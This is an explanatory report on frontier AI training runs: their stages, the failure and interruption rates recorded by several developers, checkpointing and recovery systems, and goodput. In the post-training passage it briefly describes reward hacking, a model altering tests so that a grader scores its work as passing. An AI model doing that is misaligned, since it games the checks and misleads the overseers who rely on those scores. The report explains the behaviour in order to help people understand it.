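# Frontier AI training runs as industrial operations and as experiments

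## What happens in a frontier training run, and two ways to manage it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time. A company or research institute makes one in a training run, which takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. During the run, software adjusts billions of numbers in the model, first so that it predicts text well and then so that it carries out tasks well. Restarts after failures and branches that engineers later discard all count as part of the same run. Keeping so many chips working for so long without losing progress is an industrial problem, much like those that power companies and airlines face. But the run is also like an experiment, because nobody can fully predict the abilities and behaviour of the system it produces.

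Most developers publish little about how their training runs went. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, is unusually open. It covers six models and comes with the training data, code, logs and 380 copies of the models saved during training. This section uses the largest model, which nominally has 375 billion parameters, as its example. The institute compares that model mainly with other open models, so the run is a better guide to the stages of training than to the size of the biggest runs.

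### The stages of one model

A model consists of weights (also called parameters), which are numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The K2-Horizon flagship has 379 billion weights but uses only about 24 billion at a time, because most of its layers send each piece of text, called a token, through 8 of 192 sub-networks. Each token is a word or a fragment of a word from the model's fixed list of 250,624.

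Pretraining, the first stage, teaches the model to predict the next token. The model assigns a probability to every token on the list, and the loss measures how badly it did. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

A model that gave every token on the list the same probability would have a loss of about 12.4. Near the end of the flagship's first phase, the loss averaged 0.88, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 41% on the token that came next.

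The weights change in small gradient steps. For each step, the software takes a batch of text (about 34 million tokens for the flagship), works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly that way. The optimizer, the rule that sets the size of each move, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares, so that one odd batch does not move the weight too far. This stored information is called the optimizer state. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts it at six times the memory of the weights. The flagship's finished weights fill 758 gigabytes, so its optimizer state would take up roughly 4.5 terabytes at that ratio. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the optimizer state, from which training can resume. The institute saved one about every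 250 steps.

Pretraining the flagship took 450,000 steps and 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual material, much of it machine-generated. Because this stage uses most of the computing power, the institute used small models to make the main choices beforehand. It still split the run into two phases. After 210,000 steps, it changed the data mixture, discarded the optimizer state, and raised the learning rate (which scales the size of the steps) from near zero over the next 1,000 steps. The loss jumped from 0.88 to an average of 1.10 over the first hundred steps of the new phase, and was still 0.98 after another 8 trillion tokens. The higher loss doesn't indicate a worse model, because the two phases used different text and their losses are therefore not comparable.

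Mid-training continues the same prediction task on more carefully selected data. For the flagship, it used about 1.9 trillion tokens and started from an average of four late checkpoints. Over four stages, the institute increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 500,000. It also shifted the data towards long documents, reasoning, code and records of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

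In post-training, which shapes behaviour, the institute used reinforcement learning to train five copies of the last mid-training checkpoint, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt, including any tool use, is called a rollout. A grader can score only what its designers thought to measure, and a model can earn a high score in a way they did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model that has to repair a program may alter the tests if the grader checks only that they pass.

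The institute then merged the five copies by combining their weights, which took minutes and kept most of each copy's gains. It tried out the merged model and found remaining weaknesses, for example when the software connecting the model to its tools used an unfamiliar format. To target those gaps, it ran a final round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked demonstrations. All of post-training took 13.3 days. The recipe had to change with the size of the model. On the smallest of the six, the planned reinforcement learning on mathematics made the model's outputs lose too much variety, so the institute switched to alternating between mathematics and code.

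Other developers follow the same broad sequence with different names and proportions. ByteDance's engineers divide what they call pretraining into five stages, the last optional. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501 billion weights, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens and mid-trained in two stages. Its reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 chips and produced more than 100 million rollouts. At about forty attempts a second, there were far more than any staff could read.

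### Operations discipline

One way to manage such work, operations discipline, starts from a known correct state. Power grid operators, for example, know what frequency the grid should hold. They measure departures from that value, restore it, and study each failure to keep it from recurring. This approach is described most fully in research on high-reliability organizations by La Porte, Consolini, Roberts, Rochlin, Weick and others (cited in Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009). These researchers studied two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams to learn why some organizations that handle dangerous technology have so few disasters. La Porte and Consolini reported that leaders in these organizations gave safety the same priority as performance, that the staff agreed with them, and that everyone learned from near misses as well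 as from accidents.

Weick and Sutcliffe's *Managing the Unexpected*, a short article for managers, condenses the findings into five practices: treating any lapse as a possible symptom of something larger, distrusting simple explanations, watching the work itself minute by minute, keeping spare capacity for recovery, and letting the person who knows most decide when trouble comes, whatever their rank.

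The book *Managing the Unexpected* opens with a case in which several of these practices lapsed. In May 2000 a crew set out to burn 300 acres of the Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico to clear fuel that might feed a larger fire. The fire escaped, burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes, and did $1 billion of damage. The man in charge had rated the complexity of the burn on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 instead of the correct scale of 1, 3 and 5. He had found the wrong scale on the Internet, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed the error. On the right scale, the same judgements would have put the burn at moderate to high complexity, and he was not qualified to direct a high-complexity burn. A written standard gives some protection, but only if somebody checks that it is the right one.

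The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that no amount of diligence can prevent accidents in some systems. His normal accident theory, which grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, sorts systems by two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. It is tightly coupled if a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in, because steps cannot be delayed or reordered and there are no ready substitutes. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gives a dam as an example of tight coupling with little complexity, and a university as an example of the reverse, because a great deal interacts there but a dean can take back a bad decision. In a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. At Three Mile Island, four failures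 coincided. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled each of them alone.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied Perrow's theory and the rival high-reliability theory to accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system, and found that Perrow's explained them better. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, suggest why. The organizations that the high-reliability researchers studied were, on Perrow's own definitions, neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. La Porte and Consolini describe people who work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". NASA had no such knowledge of the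 Space Shuttle. Its engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external tank at launch and still did not fully understand it, and at any time the Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for problems that had not been completely resolved.

But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only remedy he considers is redundancy, which adds complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design, loosen the coupling or build in interlocks.

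A pretraining run only partly fits Perrow's description. The chips combine their results at every gradient step, so, as Wan and colleagues point out, a single corrupted gradient from one machine can contaminate the update for all of them. Causes are also hard to separate. When the loss stops being a valid number, the source may be bad data, a bug or a faulty chip. But checkpoints let the staff stop, think and return to an earlier state, which the operators at Three Mile Island could not do, though this takes time and money. This is loose coupling by design, much as in air traffic control. It protects less well in reinforcement learning when a model can act on anything outside the run, since restoring old weights does not undo a change on somebody else's computer. And the condition that La Porte and Consolini describe, nearly full technical knowledge, holds at best for the machinery, since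 nobody has such knowledge of what the finished weights will do.

### Experimental discipline

When nobody knows the correct result beforehand, people can't control the work by returning it to a known correct state, so they have to control it through how they set it up. Before starting, they state the question, review the hazards, and set the conditions for stopping. They then record what happens.

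In a clear example from physics, Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago tested on 2 December 1942 whether a pile of uranium and graphite would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The group could not be certain of the outcome, but it had agreed in advance on the reading that would end the attempt. It drew out the last control rod in measured stages. At each stage Fermi calculated where the neutron count should level off, and the group waited to see whether it did before moving the rod again. A separate safety rod would drop into the pile automatically if the count passed a preset limit, which happened once that morning because the group had set the limit too low. Others stood by, ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution.

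Fermi could also use theory to predict what should happen at each stage. This matters for the comparison with AI because experimental discipline works best when people can predict some quantity closely enough to notice a surprise.

People who train models do sometimes describe the work as an experiment. Wan and colleagues call it "akin to a scientific experiment" to explain why ByteDance's staff interrupted jobs by hand 9,582 times in three months, mainly to make the code faster or to try new configurations. This is experiment in the fairly narrow sense of testing one setting against another, and they do not discuss there what a model might turn out to be able to do. One of the checks that goes with such a restart is purely operational, because the right answer is known exactly. The staff may rewind the run by several steps and confirm that the new code reproduces the old loss curve bit for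 bit.

### Telling which discipline applies

Managers should therefore decide whether each part of a training run is an operation or an experiment, rather than classify the run as a whole. If someone has written down the right outcome for a part, and it is clear who would detect a departure from it, operations discipline is enough for that part. If nobody has written the outcome down, more vigilant staff will not help much, because they have nothing to compare the run with.

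K2-Horizon's training loss easily passes this test. Every 30 minutes a monitoring program checks the last 35 minutes of losses. If ten steps in a row all exceed 0.97 and the highest exceeds 1.2, the program rolls the run back to a checkpoint from before the trouble. If the losses meet only a looser pair of thresholds, it just notifies the engineers. Much like the scale at Bandelier, the thresholds work only in the circumstances they were designed for. The Institute of Foundation Models warns that they need retuning whenever the normal range of the loss shifts. At the start of the second phase, the average loss was a harmless 1.10, already above the lower threshold of 0.97.

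Abilities pass only half of the test. After each stage of mid-training, the institute ran ten measures, including MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It says it evaluates models throughout development to track progress and catch regressions. A regression is a fall below an earlier score, so there is a known state to compare with. An ability that nobody wanted has no such score, and if it shows up in these measures at all, it will probably look like progress.

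Dangerous abilities need checks designed to find them, and developers run such checks. Reflection AI reports tests for help with biological and chemical weapons, for cyber offence and for loss of control, as well as evaluations by outside firms before release. The Institute of Foundation Models, however, puts the safety check last in the outline of its process. If one of the five reinforcement-learning copies had picked up a dangerous skill on its first day, the safety check would have come only after the merging and 8.6 days of fine-tuning.

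## How often training runs are interrupted, and by what

Every chip in a training run should return correct results on time. Because this standard is easy to state, developers can count how often the hardware falls short of it, and several have published their counts. The basic unit in these counts is the interruption, which is any stop of the run, planned or not.

Because the chips combine their results at every gradient step, one faulty chip can stall thousands of healthy ones. Software, or less often the staff, then replaces the faulty machine and restarts the job from the last checkpoint. In most published records the chips are Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units), typically eight to a server (also called a node or host).

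### Two records from Meta

In late 2021 Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts over two months. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. They took more than 100 hosts out of service in all. The team estimates that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts, about two-thirds of the total, based on the difference between the number of hosts removed and the number of manual restarts.

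Meta also released the run's logbook, 114 pages of notes by the engineers on call. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company wanted other researchers to be able to build on the work. *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, estimates that the job was running for only 52% to 59% of the calendar time, though the real share may be higher because the estimate assumes that the job always ran at top speed. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers models with 2, 7 and 40 billion weights, says that developers have rarely released complete logbooks, and cites only OPT's.

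Meta's record for Llama 3 405B is much shorter but more systematic. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 GPUs, during which the job stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the configuration or dataset. The other 419 were unexpected. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, whereas OPT needed at least 35 manual restarts on a sixteenth of the chips. The paper doesn't define "significant", so the comparison is loose, but automation had clearly taken over most of the routine work.

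Meta sorted the 419 unexpected interruptions by root cause. The shares below are recalculated from its counts.

| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bugs | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
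| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| Ten other causes | 36 | 8.6% |

Meta's table attributes 30.1% of interruptions to faulty GPUs, but its count of 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The count must be correct, because the counts add up to exactly 419 while the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. The error also affects the paper's share for all GPU problems, which it gives as 58.7% although they caused 268 of the 419 interruptions, or 64.0%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, repeats the 30.1%.

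Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. But a hardware fault doesn't necessarily mean a broken part. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of the failures. It also cites a study on 256 GPUs in which the share was 73%.

### How the rate grows with the number of chips

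The Llama 3 figures allow a simple projection. Fifty-four days are 1,296 hours, so an unexpected interruption came every 1,296 / 419 = 3.1 hours on average. Multiplied by 16,384 GPUs, that is about 50,700 GPU-hours per interruption, or nearly six years of work by a single GPU. If failures are independent and the hardware is equally good, the average time between interruptions on N GPUs is

T = 50,700 hours / N

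At 100,000 GPUs, this gives one interruption every 30 minutes. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gets the same figure from the same data, and estimates one interruption every three minutes for a million GPUs. Under these assumptions, the chance of running for t hours without an interruption is exp(−t/T), where T is the mean time between interruptions in hours. For Llama 3, the chance of a full day without an unexpected interruption was about 1 in 2,300.

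The formula treats all 419 interruptions as if they came from the chips, but software bugs don't become more frequent just because more chips run the same code. Leaving out the 54 software bugs lengthens the interval between interruptions at 100,000 GPUs to about 35 minutes. Epoch AI also points out that new machines fail more often during a break-in period, and that Meta's data come from after it. The Salamandra team trained on a brand-new cluster and cites its newness as a reason to expect more faulty GPUs.

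Several papers give a shorter interval for the same Llama 3 run. Wan and colleagues write that hardware failures occurred about every 2.78 hours, and *TrainMover* (2024) gives 2.7 hours between failures. These figures almost certainly come from dividing the run's 1,296 hours by all 466 stops, including the 47 that Meta planned. Hardware failures caused 78% of the other 419 stops, or about one every four hours.

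### Symptoms and causes

ByteDance has published a much larger count, organised differently. Wan and colleagues recorded incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months and sorted them by symptom. Their table adds up to 55,365 incidents:

- 39,687 explicit failures (72%), which produce an error message or an exit code. Half of them are errors from CUDA, the Nvidia software through which programs use a GPU.
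- 6,096 implicit failures (11%), which give no clear signal. In 5,506 cases the job simply hung. In 442 it slowed down, and in 148 a calculation returned NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation).
- 9,582 manual restarts (17.3%) to change code or data.

The paper's introduction gives slightly lower failure totals. Its total for implicit failures is lower by 148, exactly the number of NaN cases.

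The table omits the GPU-hours needed to turn these numbers into a failure rate. There were about seven incidents for every hundred jobs, but a job can be anything from a brief test to a run of several months. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* sets ByteDance's failure count beside a single three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, as though all the failures came from that job, implying a failure about every three minutes.

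Sorting incidents by symptom also reveals little about their causes. For one month, Wan and colleagues traced three kinds of incident in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs back to their origin. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, 41 came from users' code and 21 from the infrastructure. Of the job hangs, 5 came from users' code and 21 from the infrastructure. So ByteDance's large number of CUDA errors can't be compared with Meta's large number of faulty GPUs, even though each is the largest category in its company's table.

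Attributing failures was also a problem in a study of two research clusters at Meta, RSC-1 with about 16,000 GPUs and RSC-2 with about 8,000. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4 million jobs over 11 months. Automatic health checks examined each server every five minutes. The researchers attributed a job's failure to any fault that a check had found in the job's last ten minutes or the five minutes after it. Many failures had no such match. On both clusters, the largest category was servers that had stopped responding.

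The failure rate on RSC-1 varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a handful of servers with bad network links pushed the rate up in the summer of 2024. The recorded rate also tended to rise when staff added a health check, because the check detected a fault that had probably been there all along. A low recorded rate may therefore mean good hardware or poor monitoring.

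Hardware failures affected large jobs most. They hit only 0.2% of the jobs on RSC-1, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the GPU time. Kokolis and colleagues project an average of 1.8 hours between failures for a job on 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for one on 131,072. The paper's widely quoted figure of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs is hard to reconcile with these projections. The failure rate used for the projections implies about 29 hours for a job of that size on RSC-1, and elsewhere the paper gives around 10 hours for jobs four times as large.

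### Records from 2026

The most informative recent record, again from Meta, is *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), which lists 678 unexpected interruptions of a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The mix of causes differs a lot from that of Llama 3. Faulty GPU computation, once the leading cause, accounts for only 7.4%, which the team credits to its work on specific faults and to aggressively removing malfunctioning GPUs. High-bandwidth memory is now the leading cause, at 22.9%. Faults in devices on the PCIe bus, which connects components inside a server, rose from a negligible share to 18.0%. Another 30 interruptions involved solid-state drives, where a firmware bug was switching drives to read-only mode.

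Salpekar and colleagues warn that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes. But the rate they report for the job on 32,000 GPUs, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, would mean a failure about every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, if each server holds eight. There may be more failures per GPU at the larger size, where the network spans several buildings. They don't explain the difference, and they call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another. They use that figure to argue for a new way of recovering from failures.

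At the small end, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a 504-GPU cluster in South Korea where a group of companies trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights. Lablup, which supplies the cluster's management software, recorded 17 failures in 55 days. It relied mainly on error codes from the GPU driver, which do not cover network cards, optical cables or data links that have only slowed down. Some servers also kept working at reduced speed, which holds up all the others. The operators did not measure the speed of each training step, so they noticed these servers only when one session ran more slowly than another. Faults were concentrated in a few servers, and three of the 63 accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

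The table converts records to a common scale where possible. Only the Llama 3 row counts every unexpected stop of a single run, so the rows differ partly because the teams counted different things.

| Record | What it counts | GPU-hours per interruption | Interval at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Zhang and colleagues) | About 105 restarts for hardware, partly estimated, over 56 days | 12,700 | 8 minutes |
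| Llama 3 405B (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 419 unexpected interruptions | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| RSC-1 (Kokolis and colleagues) | Infrastructure failures in jobs above 128 GPUs | 29,500 | 18 minutes |
| RSC-2 (Kokolis and colleagues) | Infrastructure failures in jobs above 128 GPUs | 82,100 | 49 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job (Salpekar and colleagues) | Interruptions per server, assuming eight GPUs in each | 83,500 | 50 minutes |
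| Solar Open cluster (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 17 failures, mostly from GPU error codes | 39,100 | 23 minutes |

Apart from OPT, the estimates for 100,000 GPUs range from 18 to 50 minutes. RSC-1 and RSC-2 fall near opposite ends of that range, although one company built both to the same design with the same type of GPU. Thirty minutes is a reasonable central guess, but little more than a guess. For a model trained with 480 GPUs, *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware issues "almost every week", which would be in line with the better rows of the table.

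Reinforcement learning has a different pattern of failure because some servers generate rollouts while others update the weights. Reflection AI logged 99 failures in its main reinforcement-learning deployment, and its software resolved 89 of them automatically. A failure in the part that updates the weights required restarting the job. On the rollout servers, staff sometimes had to stop a program that kept crashing, or mark a server as unhealthy when the automation was too slow to do so. Reflection AI cautions that these figures describe how it recovered from failures, not how often failures occur.

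### Silent data corruption

Most of the faults above stop the job or at least leave an error code. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip returns a wrong number, the run continues, and the error spreads through the shared update. Staff notice, if at all, when the loss behaves strangely, a calculation returns NaN, or the model does badly on a test. In one case at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues found that 32 adjacent weights, out of 2 trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. They traced those weights to a server and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

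Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of how such faults affect training, reports that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. According to the study, training stresses hardware enough to expose defects that the manufacturer's stress tests would likely miss. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical errors and silent corruption, counted together, caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, all from seven hosts. These counts include only the corruption that somebody noticed, so the true frequency could be considerably higher.

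Finding the faulty machine can take a long time. At Meta, investigations of the 37 interruptions lasted from several hours to several days. ByteDance's engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find a fault that affected only certain types of data and did not reliably recur. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that most hardware failures in its training runs, which used up to 4,096 GPUs, came from corrupted GPU memory that did not always raise an error code. The Falcon team ran large matrix multiplications at each start-up to catch such GPUs, and checked for NaN values in the messages between machines during training.

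To find hosts whose arithmetic errors directly alter the model, Meta's engineers create a known correct state to compare with. They run the same short training job separately on each host, with the same data in the same order. They choose settings that make every operation give identical output for identical input, which means giving up some of the usual speed optimisations. After a fixed number of steps, all the hosts should have produced exactly the same checkpoint, so a host whose checkpoint differs from the rest is suspect even if it has never reported an error.

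### What the records leave out

These records cover interruptions and mostly describe the hardware problems behind them. None counts how often a model turned out to have an unexpected ability. If a model gained an unwanted ability on a day when every chip worked, there would be no entry for that day. Zhang and colleagues also describe how they handled sudden rises in the loss, but the loss doesn't reveal individual abilities.

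Interruption counts can hide deliberate changes to what a model learns. During Llama 3's pretraining, Meta raised the share of non-English text and mathematics to improve performance in those areas. If such a change required a stop, Meta counted it among the 47 planned interruptions, along with firmware upgrades. The Institute of Foundation Models distinguishes automatic restarts from interventions, which it defines as deliberate human changes to a run's configuration, data or code. But it groups restarts by how far they set the run back, whatever the cause, so restarts caused by a broken cable and by an unstable model can fall into the same category.

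OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not seem to have published comparable counts. Google's estimate for silent corruption covers only one kind of fault. Epoch AI notes that hardware manufacturers rarely disclose failure data either, and its projections for a million GPUs and beyond are based on those 54 days at Meta.

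## How a run is saved and restarted

After an interruption, a training run should continue as if nothing had happened. This requires a checkpoint that contains the weights, the optimizer state and the run's position in the training data, which keeps the model from repeating or skipping text. Each full pretraining checkpoint of Reflection AI's Beam took up 7.7 terabytes. Developers can judge a recovery by how long training was stopped and how many steps had to be repeated.

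### From failure to resumed training

Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust, the system that keeps ByteDance's training jobs running. Its first step is to detect faults. Without dedicated checks, a job with a dead network card waits until its communication times out, after about 10 minutes. ByteRobust detects a crashed operating system in about 2 seconds, a lost GPU in 10 and a dead network card in 30. It also monitors the training itself, and treats a fivefold jump in the loss or 10 minutes without traffic between machines as a warning sign.

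ByteRobust isolates suspect machines without waiting for a precise diagnosis, which can take hours while thousands of healthy GPUs sit idle. If an alert clearly points to one machine, the system removes that machine at once. Otherwise it stops the job and runs hardware tests. If every machine passes, it restarts the job in case the fault was temporary. If training fails again, it undoes recent code changes.

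As a last resort, the system searches for the faulty machine by replaying a shortened version of the job on small groups of machines. For example, it first divides 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, into consecutive groups of four, then regroups them by the remainder when their number is divided by six. If the group containing machines 12 to 15 fails in the first replay, and the group containing 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails in the second, the faulty machine must be 13, the only one in both groups. This works if only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is usual. Only 1.23% of failures in 19 large jobs needed this search, while removing a machine in response to an alert resolved 32.5%.

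A hung job leaves no error message, so ByteRobust compares what each process is doing during the hang. Most healthy machines will be at the same point in the code. The system flags the others as possibly faulty and removes the whole group of machines they belong to. This group often has eight machines, of which usually only one or two are faulty. In one case the system removed six machines and resumed training. Several days of background stress tests then showed that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

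The replacements are warm standbys, machines that have already run self-checks and loaded the necessary software. ByteDance estimates from past failure rates how many machines are likely to fail at the same time, and keeps enough standbys to cover 99% of cases. For a job on 1,024 machines, that means four standbys. Reflection AI trains on only 16 of the 18 servers in each rack and runs less important work on the other two until a training job needs them.

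Finally, the machines load the last checkpoint and recompute the steps since then. Many developers keep checkpoints in remote storage, which is slow to read, and save them perhaps every 30 minutes. ByteRobust saves one at every step in the main memory of the training machines. It puts a second copy on a machine outside the original's group, so that removing a whole group can't destroy both. After silent data corruption, the newest checkpoint may be damaged too, so the staff have to go back to one from before the corruption.

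Wan and colleagues found that saving a run at every step slowed training by less than 0.9%. They measured this on a test cluster with 16,384 GPUs of a different type from those used in the production runs behind their other results.

Automation doesn't guarantee a quick restart. *From Detection to Recovery* counts 12 series of automatic retries, with 73 attempts in total, on the 504-GPU Solar Open cluster. Only four series succeeded, but manual recovery did worse, succeeding 12.5% of the time. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours with manual recovery. Restarting a job every 11 minutes achieves little while the cause of the failure remains.

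### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on checkpoints, and saving too rarely wastes it on repeated steps. Epoch AI expresses the share of time lost as

L(t) = c/t + g·λ·t/2

where

- t is the time between checkpoints,
- c is the training time lost to each save,
- g is the number of GPUs,
- λ is the failure rate of a single GPU.

The term c/t is the cost of saving. The other term is the cost of repeated work: failures arrive at a rate of g·λ and are equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so each one destroys t/2 of progress on average. L is smallest where its derivative, −c/t² + g·λ/2, is zero, so the best interval is

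t = √(2c / (g·λ))

At this interval the two costs are equal. Epoch AI notes that Young had published an equivalent formula in 1974.

Suppose each save takes 5 seconds on 16,384 GPUs, and each GPU fails about once in 50,000 hours, as in Llama 3's training. A failure then occurs about every 10,990 seconds, and the best interval between saves is √(2 × 5 × 10,990) ≈ 331 seconds, or about 5.5 minutes. Saving takes 5/331 = 1.5% of the time and repeated work takes another 1.5%, for a total loss of 3%. For Llama 3 405B, Epoch AI estimates from Meta's storage speed that a save took about 2.4 seconds, which gives an interval of about 4 minutes and a loss of 2.1%.

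Because of the square root, four times as many GPUs only double the loss. Faster saving also shortens the best interval. Each ByteRobust save held up training for about 0.02 seconds in the test on 16,384 GPUs. With that value for c, the formula gives an interval of 21 seconds, about the length of one training step in Meta's largest runs. So saving at every step is close to optimal if saves are that fast.

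The formula leaves out the time needed to restart, although Epoch AI lists it among the costs of a failure. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, includes it by adding separate losses for checkpointing, recovery and repeated work. An average restart time of R adds g·λ·R to the loss. This term doesn't depend on t, so the best interval stays the same, but the total loss can change a lot. Wan and colleagues found that restarting a job on about 10,000 GPUs often took more than 10 minutes with conventional methods. In the example above, 10-minute restarts would add 5.5 percentage points to the loss, bringing it to about 8.5%.

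The omission matters more for larger clusters. Epoch AI calculates that a training run for a model of Llama's size could use about 70 million GPUs before failures came as fast as the run could save checkpoints. But if each failure stops every GPU for 10 minutes, a run on only 300,000 GPUs would fail as fast as it could restart.

Restarts also tend to take longer on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that Meta's software took 17 seconds to re-establish the connections between 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000. Finding replacements for failed hardware could take five minutes without standbys, and the first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of about 20 seconds. In all, a restart took up to 10 minutes. If a failure occurred every 18 minutes and each restart took 10, only 44% of the time would be left for training.

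Meta divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue. The returning group copies the current weights directly from GPUs in the healthy groups. It contributes a gradient of zero during that step, after which all groups have the same weights again. This cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and, by Meta's calculation, raised effective training time from 44% to 80%. The benefit depends heavily on the failure rate, though. At the per-GPU failure rate Meta recorded on 32,000 GPUs, a run on 100,000 would have a failure every 50 minutes, and ordinary 10-minute restarts would already leave 80% of the time for training.

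### 97% and 77%

ByteDance's best-known result comes from a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, in which the effective training time ratio (ETTR) levelled off at up to 97%. Wan and colleagues define ETTR as productive training time divided by the job's wall-clock time. The ratio fell slightly late in the run, after engineers had introduced new code for longer inputs.

Reflection AI reports 77.0% goodput for Beam's pretraining, which took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. It defines goodput as the time spent on steps kept in the final training trajectory, divided by the run's total wall-clock time. If a failure sends the run back to an earlier checkpoint, the time spent on the discarded steps counts as lost. ByteDance's term "productive training time" may or may not include such steps.

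The two figures also cover different kinds of lost time. Beam's total includes 1.7 days when Reflection AI was using the cluster for other purposes. Without those days, goodput would be about 83%. Beam's run also had to recover 103 times, nearly five times a day, whereas Wan and colleagues list 175 incidents for their three-month run, or about two a day. So the 20-point gap between the published figures is weak evidence of which company's recovery system is better.

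Goodput understates the loss from a restart because it counts the slow steps afterward as fully productive. After each restart, Beam typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. The slow steps lowered the share of the chips' theoretical computing power that the run used, which was 21% at steady speed but averaged 18%. Because of the unproductive time and the slow steps together, the run did only about two-thirds of the work that the same chips would have done in 21.9 days at steady speed.

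ETTR doesn't have a fixed meaning either. *LayerCheck* (2026), a paper on faster checkpointing, defines it as training time divided by the sum of training, checkpointing and recovery time. A day when the cluster did other work would not affect that ratio.

Goodput is more useful for comparing parts of the same run. For the last fifth of Beam's pretraining steps, Reflection AI restarted the run with the fixes it had collected, including better hardware checks and a different checkpoint frequency. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The real improvement is somewhat smaller, because nearly all of the 1.7 days of other work must have fallen in the earlier part. Without those days, the earlier figure is about 80%. The gain of about 12 points is still large, and it came from standard operating practices.

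### Loosely coupled learners

On much larger clusters, good repairs may not be enough. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team led by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and Zachary Charles, simulates a cluster of 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 13 seconds. The team measures goodput, the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful steps, which falls when the run uses fewer chips. If every failure stops the whole run, goodput is 18%. If the run can drop the affected chips and continue with the others, goodput is still only 40%, because all the chips have to pause while the system rearranges the work.

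The simulated chips fail nearly six times as often as the GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 run. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 2.4 million chips would have failures about as often as a simulated cluster of 415,000. Simulated clusters on either side of that size, with 300,000 and 600,000 chips, have goodput of 80% and 69% if the run can drop failed chips. Failures do reduce goodput, but the simulation's figures for 2.4 million chips probably exaggerate the loss.

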